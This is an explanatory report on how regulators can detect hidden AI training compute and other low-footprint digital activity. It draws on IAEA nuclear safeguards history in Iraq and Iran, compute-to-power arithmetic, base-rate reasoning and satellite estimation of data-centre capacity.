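# How regulators detect AI and other digital activities that leave little physical trace

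## What regulators can see of a digital activity

Regulatory detection means establishing whether a person, company or state is doing something that a rule forbids or that it should have reported. Much of the practice grew up around heavy industry. A nuclear reactor or chemical plant occupies a large, unusual building, gives off heat or chemicals, and depends on equipment that few firms sell, so inspectors can start by looking for sites. This method works poorly for digital activities. A company can train an artificial intelligence (AI) model on machines that belong to someone else, a trading firm can manipulate a market from a rented server, and a person at home can use a program to enter a computer network on another continent. These are low-footprint activities, meaning that they need no large, distinctive building, emission or shipment.

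Digital activities still leave traces, meaning anything that an outsider can observe or ask for, such as heat, power use, purchases, logs, payments or witnesses. Detection is difficult because someone other than the regulator usually holds the records, and lawful businesses leave very similar ones.

AI policy has so far relied on the part of AI that has a large physical footprint. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can oversee AI through its hardware. Large-scale training often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, and officials can count and withhold chips far more easily than data or software. The argument is strongest for the biggest projects. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked in *How to Catch a GPU* what happens as projects shrink, and concluded that the search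 for hidden computing capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to fail first.

### Four kinds of low footprint

The simplest kind is a small site. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a processor made for AI work. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, so analysts can usually find it in satellite images. A hundred fit inside a 12-metre container, with cooling units like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of US commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If an operator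 is hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents going undetected.

An activity can also be spread across many unremarkable places. In decentralised training, developers train one model on machines at many sites linked by ordinary networks, so an inspector who visits any one site finds only a fragment of the training run. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that a violation run on thousands of consumer devices would undermine the parts of their verification scheme that focus on AI chips.

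Sometimes regulators can see a site, but its operator has not declared what it is used for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate violations for this reason. A satellite image can show whether a data centre exists, but not whether the chips inside are forecasting the weather or training a model that needed a licence.

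Finally, the actor may have no site of its own. It may rent machines from a cloud provider or release software that runs on other people's computers. Those computers are in a building somewhere, but its owner may not know about the violation, and the useful evidence is in account records and logs. An actor can easily be of more than one kind. For example, a developer who rents a few hundred chips from each of ten providers is both dispersed and without a site.

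### Existence, identity and purpose

A regulator needs to know whether an activity exists, who is behind it and what it is for. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

In May 2021, for example, police in the West Midlands of England raided a unit on an industrial estate in Sandwell after a tip-off, expecting to find a cannabis farm, the BBC's *Sandwell Bitcoin mine found stealing electricity* reported. Meyer (2021), in *British cops thought they were busting a pot farm*, lists the signs that persuaded them: visitors at different times of the day, visible wiring and ventilation ducts, and a strong heat signature picked up by a drone. Inside they found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin, that is, running calculations around the clock to earn cryptocurrency. The police had correctly inferred that the unit was using a lot of power, but they were wrong about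 what for. Mining is legal in Britain, and the suspected offence was the theft of thousands of pounds' worth of electricity.

A regulator can also know who bought a chip without knowing where it is running. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them, but its catalogue of data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips. The catalogue covers only large facilities, so a fuller search would locate more.

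### Five routes to detection

**Declarations.** An income tax return is a familiar example of a declaration. Declarations cost the regulator little and can include the purpose of an activity, which a drone camera can't record. A violator can lie or fail to declare. But if operators must report every site above a certain size, failing to report one is an offence in itself, and the regulator doesn't have to prove what the owner was doing there.

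Physical traces include the heat over the Sandwell unit, cooling equipment and power use. An outsider can often observe these without anyone's permission. Wasil and colleagues also list ways to avoid detection, including building underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water, and placing the data centre inside a power plant, where its power use is hard to separate from everything else.

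**Intermediaries' records.** An intermediary is a firm that stands between the regulator and the activity and keeps records of it. Banks, the familiar example, file suspicious activity reports in the United States with the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Wasil and colleagues describe one report from the early 2010s that led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. For computing, the intermediaries are chip sellers, cloud providers and power utilities. They keep many of their records for billing, so the records exist before anyone suspects wrongdoing. The regulator still needs a legal right to see them, and a buyer can put a shell company's name on the invoice.

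Regulators can learn about a digital activity from people who know of it, and the best numbers on such tips come from workplace fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases with data from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, and over half of the tips came from employees, Accounting Today reported. Tips were almost three times as likely to uncover a fraud as internal audits, the next most common method, according to CFO Brew. The typical fraud still ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. The study includes only frauds that came to light, so it gives no detection rate for fraud as a whole. Money can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the sanctions that follow from their information, and three of them shared $83 million after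 a 2016 case against the bank Merrill Lynch. Tips are less likely when an operation is small, because fewer people know about it.

Some digital activities are discovered because a victim notices them, as when a cardholder finds an unfamiliar payment on a statement and calls the bank. Victims can report activity that nobody was looking for, which makes their reports useful for detecting intrusions by software. But they can report it only after the harm has begun, and a secret AI training run has no victim when it takes place.

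### From computation to megawatts

Much of the debate about AI oversight concerns the size of training runs, which is usually measured in an abstract unit, floating-point operations (FLOP). Training builds an AI model from data, and inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both consist of very large numbers of these simple arithmetic operations. FLOP counts the total, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine performs them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the rate corresponds to the car's speed.

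Rules about training usually concern the total, while a building's power draw depends on the rate. To get from one to the other, one has to assume how long the run lasts:

number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training)

A training run of 10^25 FLOP, about what developers used for the most powerful models as of 2024, would take about 2,900 H100 chips running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. NVIDIA advertises nearly double, but according to a footnote in its datasheet, that figure applies only to calculations that use sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so this estimate uses 40% of peak speed.

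Each H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies this by 1.82 to account for other computing equipment and by 1.14 for cooling and losses in the building, which gives about 1.45 kilowatts (kW) per chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kW each. At 1.4 kW per chip, the run needs about 4 MW. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs ten times as much, with 29,000 chips drawing 40 MW. Laws that require developers to notify a regulator set their thresholds in this range. The 96 AI data centres in one Epoch AI dataset have a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, an average of about 200 MW each, so the smaller run would use about 2% of an average centre's capacity.

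The result moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions (40% utilisation throughout) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 100 days, 1.4 kW per chip | 2,900 chips, 4 MW | 29,000 chips, 40 MW |
| H100, 100 days, 1.7 kW per chip | 2,900 chips, 5 MW | 29,000 chips, 49 MW |
| H100, one year, 1.4 kW per chip | 800 chips, 1.1 MW | 8,000 chips, 11 MW |
| Rubin, 100 days, 16-bit, 2.5 kW per chip | 720 chips, 1.8 MW | 7,200 chips, 18 MW |
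| Rubin, 100 days, 8-bit, 2.5 kW per chip | 165 chips, 0.4 MW | 1,650 chips, 4 MW |

The 1.7 kW row uses Epoch AI's estimate of overhead for sites with a later Nvidia system at peak load, which is 2.44 times chip power. The overhead matters less than the length of the run, because a developer willing to wait a year needs only slightly more than a quarter of the chips. Newer hardware also reduces the power needed. For Rubin, its 2026 generation, Nvidia specifies 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip in 16-bit arithmetic, 17.5 × 10^15 in less precise 8-bit arithmetic, and 40,000 chips to a 100 MW site. On the generous assumption that a developer could do a whole run in 8-bit at the same utilisation, 10^26 FLOP on Rubin would draw no more power than 10^25 on H100s. The 10 MW rule of thumb for satellites changes too, because an H100-equivalent is a measure of performance, not electricity. Rubin chips that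 match 10,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic draw about 6 MW.

Better software also reduces the power needed to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that improvements in language model algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports the trend for chips. If both trends held for two years, a developer could train a model to the same level of ability with roughly a twelfth of the power.

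Training compute is only a proxy for risk, which nobody can measure directly. Developers can improve a finished model with further training that takes far less computation than the original run. Training compute also leaves out inference, the computation a model uses to answer users. Each answer takes very little, but a popular model's answers can add up to far more computation than its training did.

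### Why rare violations are hard to police

Suppose a regulator watches 10,000 sites, 10 of which are breaking the rule. Its test catches 95% of violators and flags 1% of innocent sites (its false-alarm rate). Because 9,990 of the sites are innocent, the test produces about 100 false alarms on average and only 9.5 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is real.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked through the same problem for lie detectors, using an example of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, they would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. If they required stronger signs of deception to fail someone, they would wrongly fail only 39 but miss 8 of the spies. The Council assumed a more accurate polygraph than the evidence supported, so the actual trade-off between missing spies and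 failing loyal employees would be worse.

Violators are harder to pick out among smaller sites, because the test is weaker and there are more innocent sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 2023 estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary commercial customers also have a load of about 0.1 MW. But if sales records let the regulator test only 500 sites, with all 10 violators among them, it would get about 5 false alarms instead of 100.

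A second test helps even more. Doctors who screen for a rare disease usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, which is often more invasive or expensive. The National Research Council counted the lack of any such follow-up among the polygraph's chief defects. Suppose the regulator retests the 109 or so flagged sites with a second test that is only as accurate as the first. It flags 9 of the violators again and clears all but one of the innocent sites, so nine in ten of the remaining alarms are real. However, about one violator in ten now escapes, up from one in twenty.

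This works only if the two tests are independent, meaning that innocent sites that trigger the first are no more likely than other innocent sites to trigger the second. Heat and electricity use are not independent. A Bitcoin mine gives off a lot of heat and uses a lot of electricity, so a meter reading in Sandwell would have made the police more confident in their mistake. If half of the 100 innocent sites always triggered both tests for a shared reason like this, around 50 false alarms would remain, and only 15% of the remaining alarms would be real. A purchase record or an employee's account is a better second test than another measurement of the same heat.

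## How nuclear inspectors look for undeclared plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear programmes into weapons programmes. States without nuclear weapons that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) must declare their nuclear material and let IAEA inspectors verify it. The agency calls these checks safeguards, and proposals for inspecting AI often start from them. Safeguards work well at declared plants, but inspectors have a much poorer record of finding undeclared ones.

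### Keeping count of declared material

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, or highly enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that most readily sustains a chain reaction, from the 0.7% found in nature. The IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched once it is at least 20% uranium-235, and weapons typically use about 90%.

The state first gives the IAEA the design of each plant and a list of the nuclear material in it. Inspectors compare the building with the drawings, count items, weigh containers and send samples to a laboratory. They also seal containers that should stay shut and install cameras, so that they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit. At the end of each accounting period the operator takes stock, much as a shop does:

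material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The amount of material that seems to be missing is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant processes 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and the standard deviation of the combined error is 1%, or 10 kg. If inspectors will tolerate a false alarm in one year out of 20, they can raise the alarm only when more than about 16 kg seems to be missing. They would notice the removal of 8 kg only about one time in five. Monthly stocktaking makes a sudden removal of that size obvious, because the error in each month's figures is much smaller. It helps less if the operator removes the 8 kg gradually, taking two-thirds of a kilogram every month.

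Eight kilograms is the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* of 2022 defines this as roughly the amount that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn each nuclear material into metal bomb components.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
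|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Either one in a pure chemical compound | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors use these times to decide how often to visit. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the agency's principle that detection should take about as long as conversion. In practice, the two times match only roughly. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). A state that removed a pure compound the day after an inspection could therefore make the metal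 components before the next one, though it would still have to assemble the weapon.

The quantities are also open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. Member states therefore treat the choice of figure as a political question, even though it looks technical.

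### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq passed IAEA inspections throughout the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons programme. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and accounted for the declared reactor fuel. Iraq did some of the secret work in other buildings there that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. Within months they uncovered an attempt to enrich uranium with giant electromagnets, a method that used a lot of electricity. The United States had used it in the Second World War, and most experts considered it obsolete. The leads came from outside the safeguards system. A defector described the programme, and American laboratories found enriched uranium on the clothes of hostages whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha.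 Satellite images then showed Iraqis moving large equipment. In June 1991 inspectors photographed a convoy carrying the magnets while guards fired over their heads. The following month Iraq admitted to the programme, which it had hidden for about nine years.

The main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, needed so much electricity that it should have been conspicuous, but it had no security fence of its own and drew its power through a buried cable from a substation several kilometres away. Coalition aircraft bombed the site during the war, though no one had recognised what it was for.

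Iraq had also planned to exploit the gap between inspections. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq disclosed that it had begun a crash programme in August 1990 to make a bomb from the declared reactor fuel. Inspectors had been counting that fuel correctly, but they did not visit often enough to be sure of stopping such a plan.

### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1993 the IAEA began to redesign safeguards so that inspectors could check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. It could make some of the changes under its existing powers. It needed new legal authority for the rest, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which each state chooses whether to accept.

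A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must declare its uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, relevant research that uses no nuclear material, and trade in certain equipment, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can then compare these declarations with one another. If a state makes parts for 5,000 centrifuges but declares a plant with 1,000, inspectors can ask it to account for the difference.

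The protocol also provides for "complementary access" to places where the state has declared no nuclear material, often at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that measure the isotopes in single particles. Such particles are hard to remove. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. IAEA inspectors took samples there the following February and found processed uranium, although Iran had already emptied the site.

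Inspectors still need permission to enter a site. The International Crisis Group reports that Iran agreed to let the IAEA into two other suspect sites only after negotiation. The agreement came in August 2020, about seven months after the IAEA asked for access.

If the agency finds nothing wrong after reviewing all its information on a state, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. The IAEA words its definition carefully, saying that inspectors have found "no indications" of undeclared activity. The agency may then relax some checks at declared plants, which makes it more important that the conclusion is right.

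### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. Western intelligence agencies had probably been watching it already. IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003 and found a pilot plant with more than 100 centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate out the lighter uranium-235. Iran was also building underground halls nearby for about 50,000 more. It had started its centrifuge programme in 1985, 17 years before the announcement.

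Building Natanz in secret was not in itself a violation, because the rule that then applied to Iran normally required a state to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran did break its obligations by testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium at a workshop in Tehran. It delayed inspectors from taking samples there and renovated the building, but they still found particles of enriched uranium in August 2003.

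Environmental samples could also mislead. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, which looked like evidence that Iran had produced it. Iran said the particles had come in on second-hand centrifuge parts. About two years later, after testing parts from Pakistan, the IAEA concluded that this explained most of the particles. The laboratories had identified the material correctly, but the particles alone couldn't show who had made it.

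Iran disclosed the second enrichment plant it was building only when other governments were about to. It told the IAEA in a letter on 21 September 2009, and four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had known about the site for years. The plant was at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. American officials argued that it was meant for weapons, because 3,000 centrifuges were far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb. Iran said that it had decided in 2007 to build the plant. Commercial satellite images showed construction at the site as early as 2002 to 2004, but not what it was for.

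Some of Iran's undeclared work took longer still to surface. The IAEA investigated Iran's covert activities from 2002 to 2015 and again from 2019 onwards, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025). The resulting report, completed in May 2025, covered four places where Iran had used or kept nuclear material without declaring it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* notes that the agency found clear violations but no evidence of a current secret programme. The IAEA said Iran's organised weapons programme had ended in 2003, so inspectors were largely reconstructing events from at least 16 years earlier.

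### Why a centrifuge plant is harder to spot than a reactor

A reactor that gives off one megawatt of heat produces roughly one gram of plutonium a day. To make 8 kg in a year, a reactor has to shed about 22 megawatts of heat continuously, usually through cooling towers or into a river. To extract the plutonium, the state must then dissolve the used fuel, which releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that monitors can detect at a distance.

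Specialists measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Starting from natural uranium, it takes about 5,400 units to produce 90% enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. At 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, a typical figure for modern centrifuges, that requires about 270,000 kilowatt-hours. Over a year, the average draw is 31 kilowatts, about one seven-hundredth of the reactor's heat. Centrifuges that used three times as much electricity would still draw less than 0.1 megawatts, the load of an ordinary commercial building. Enrichment also releases very little gas, because the machines run below atmospheric pressure and a leak mostly lets air in.

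Reactors can escape notice too, at least before they start up. Syria enclosed one in a plain-looking building in its eastern desert, and Israel bombed it in September 2007. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

The more useful evidence of a centrifuge programme comes from its purchases and from people who know about it. The machines need high-strength metals, precise bearings and special electrical equipment, which few states can make without outside help. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship on its way to Libya diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Investigators traced the parts to the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had also supplied Iran.

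### What the IAEA can account for in Iran in 2026

Inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed several of them. The IAEA then withdrew its staff, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The agency's last estimate of the uranium stockpile is therefore for 13 June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts it at 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

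The agency has not seen this material since. Iran allowed some visits to undamaged sites until the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June. In the following quarter they had no access to any facility, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reported that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that all inspections in the latest quarter had again been at Bushehr.

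By then the IAEA could not say where the 440.9 kg was, nor another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It also could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. But in June the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, described a widespread impression that the material was still near Isfahan, where Iran had stored it.

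Some gaps in the IAEA's knowledge predate the bombing. Inspectors have not entered Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so the agency can't say how many centrifuges the country has. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol that month. It also stopped following a rule that requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Shortly before the first attacks, Iran did declare a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and still doesn't know exactly where it is. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places it in a mountain tunnel complex there.

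Satellites can fill in only some of this. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and activity at two other sites, but said it could not establish the purpose without going inside.

The missing uranium also makes a future secret plant harder to find. Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes about 60 separative work units per significant quantity, if the waste contains 20% uranium-235. That is about 1% of the work needed when starting from natural uranium, so Iran could do it in a far smaller plant than Natanz or Fordow.

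### Three inspections or seven

No inspection system removes all doubt, and governments have to decide how much they will accept. According to the article in War on the Rocks, an online journal on defence and strategy, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three.

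Suppose 100 suspicious tremors occurred each year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. With three visits they would have a 14% chance of catching at least one test, and with seven a 31% chance. Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors. Whether 14% or 31% is enough depends on how much harm a few undetected tests could do, how strongly a modest risk of discovery would deter the other side, and how much inspectors might learn about unrelated military secrets on each visit.

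The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that left underground testing legal but banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations without visiting each other's territory.

### What AI researchers take from this record

Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to verify an agreement on AI, grouped by whose cooperation they need. Many closely resemble methods used to verify nuclear agreements.

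| Cooperation needed | Methods | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| None from the suspected state | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Images of Fordow, the exiles' report on Natanz, the parts bound for Libya |
| Access granted by the state | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Visits to declared plants, complementary access |
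| Rules for hardware makers | Chips that report their location, chips that report unauthorised use | Seals and cameras |

In Iraq and Iran, the first lead usually came from methods in the top row, and inspectors then used their access to confirm it. Wasil and colleagues expect each method to miss some violations and propose combining methods so that one can catch what another misses. They compiled the list from the literature and informal interviews and present it as a starting point. Satellite searches and power metering have technical problems, and the chip-based methods still need development.

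Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem much as the IAEA did after Iraq. A verifier must check that declared computing was what the operator said it was, and also that there was no undeclared computing, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. They propose six layers of evidence:

- security features built into AI chips, which could keep a trustworthy log of what each chip did
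- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a chip's power use, combined with repeating part of the declared work on a trusted computer
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer, once complete, is meant to verify compliance without the others, so a violator would have to defeat all six. This is more ambitious than having many methods, and most of it does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

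Material accounting also has a counterpart in AI. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. A data centre's operator would then account for its chips' working hours and show that too few were left over for a forbidden training run. Environmental sampling has no counterpart. Uranium particles can reveal a site years after the work has ended, but a computation leaves no residue on the chip, and an operator can erase the logs.

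Baker and colleagues also suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors can. The IAEA's board did something similar in June 2025, when it found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to cooperate fully over undeclared sites. Under this approach, inspectors don't have to prove what is at a site they can't enter, but the finding doesn't establish why they were refused access. Iran now says that it cannot admit inspectors while the United States threatens to bomb the places they would visit.

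Iran's complaint is an extreme case of a problem that may limit any agreement on AI. According to a summary in War on the Rocks, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can also show it where the other is vulnerable. The problem is worst when forbidden and permitted work happen in the same building. A missile silo has one obvious use, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector who checks the fermenter may also learn a company's trade secrets. Large AI data centres are as visible as silos, but their uses are as hard to tell apart as a fermenter's. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might have to learn how the chips are connected and how heavily the developer uses them.

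Under the Additional Protocol, a state can protect some of its secrets from nuclear inspectors by covering sensitive equipment or restricting where they go, provided that they can still answer the question they came with. Baker and colleagues want to do the same for AI with technology that checks a claim without revealing the model or its data. This would probably not be enough, according to the article in War on the Rocks. A rival could use even a series of brief compliance reports to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, particularly if it combined them with satellite images and hiring records. It could also store the reports and analyse them again years later with better AI, so a state would have to judge in advance what its data might later reveal.

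## Finding AI data centres by satellite, permit and power record

The largest AI data centres draw as much electricity as a city, while a centrifuge plant can run on no more than an ordinary commercial building uses. Researchers with no right to enter these data centres have measured dozens of them. The most detailed public record is a database that Epoch AI launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites. It covered 75 sites by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, and now covers 96. The site with the most power is an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, where the computing equipment alone can draw 1,037 MW.

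Few of these sites were secret, so the database is better evidence of how well outsiders can measure data centres than of how well they can find them.

### Locating a candidate

The search usually starts with written sources, such as the company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other people's databases listed in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. For example, The New York Times alerted Epoch's researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, the researchers searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because these matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

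From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory, so Epoch AI checks for a combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. These features vary between countries. Substations are usually outdoors in the United States but often indoors in China.

Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel is ten metres across, show land clearing and new buildings. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts have to buy images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. They usually have time to do so, since Epoch AI found that sites in its first set of large data centres took, or were projected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of capacity. However, companies open such sites in stages, so some of the chips may be running long before construction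 ends.

### From fans to chips

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses ends up as heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

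total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is what the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling from these figures. A permit document lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of heat removed for every three gallons a minute, so that capacity works out to 211.7 MW, within 1% of the estimate. Cooling capacity is between IT power and total facility power. If total facility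 power is 1.2 times IT power, the building's IT power is between about 175 and 210 MW.

To estimate the number of chips from a site's power, an analyst has to know which chips it uses. Epoch AI usually doesn't know, so it infers them from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* assumes a mix of four kinds of Google chip and estimates that the whole site has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, the building with the seven towers would hold roughly 150,000 to 175,000 H100-equivalents.

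The ratio varies widely between sites:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Stargate, Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Google, Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.19 |
| Huawei, Horinger | up to 286 MW | about 78,000 | about 3.7 |

The Horinger row comes from *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which applies the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimate that the campus has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, although it has up to 30% as much power. Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, partly because of US export controls. An analyst who measured the cooling at Horinger correctly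 but assumed that it had the same chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate its computing capacity about fourfold. Inferring computing capacity from power would be especially unreliable for an undeclared site, because the analyst might not know who owned it, let alone which chips the owner had bought.

### How large the errors are

According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity can be double or half what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of that figure. This probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers tuned it on the same data. They also suggest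 that 80% of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so for an estimate of 100 MW, the true value would usually be between 71 and 140 MW.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

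Researchers look for mistakes in their estimates of a site's power use by comparing sources. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which the AI developer OpenAI uses, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147. Air-quality permits are often among the best sources, because operators have to state the number and power of their diesel backup generators. Operators often install enough generators to cover the site's peak load, but at the largest AI sites they increasingly install fewer, so an analyst who relied on the permit alone would underestimate that load.

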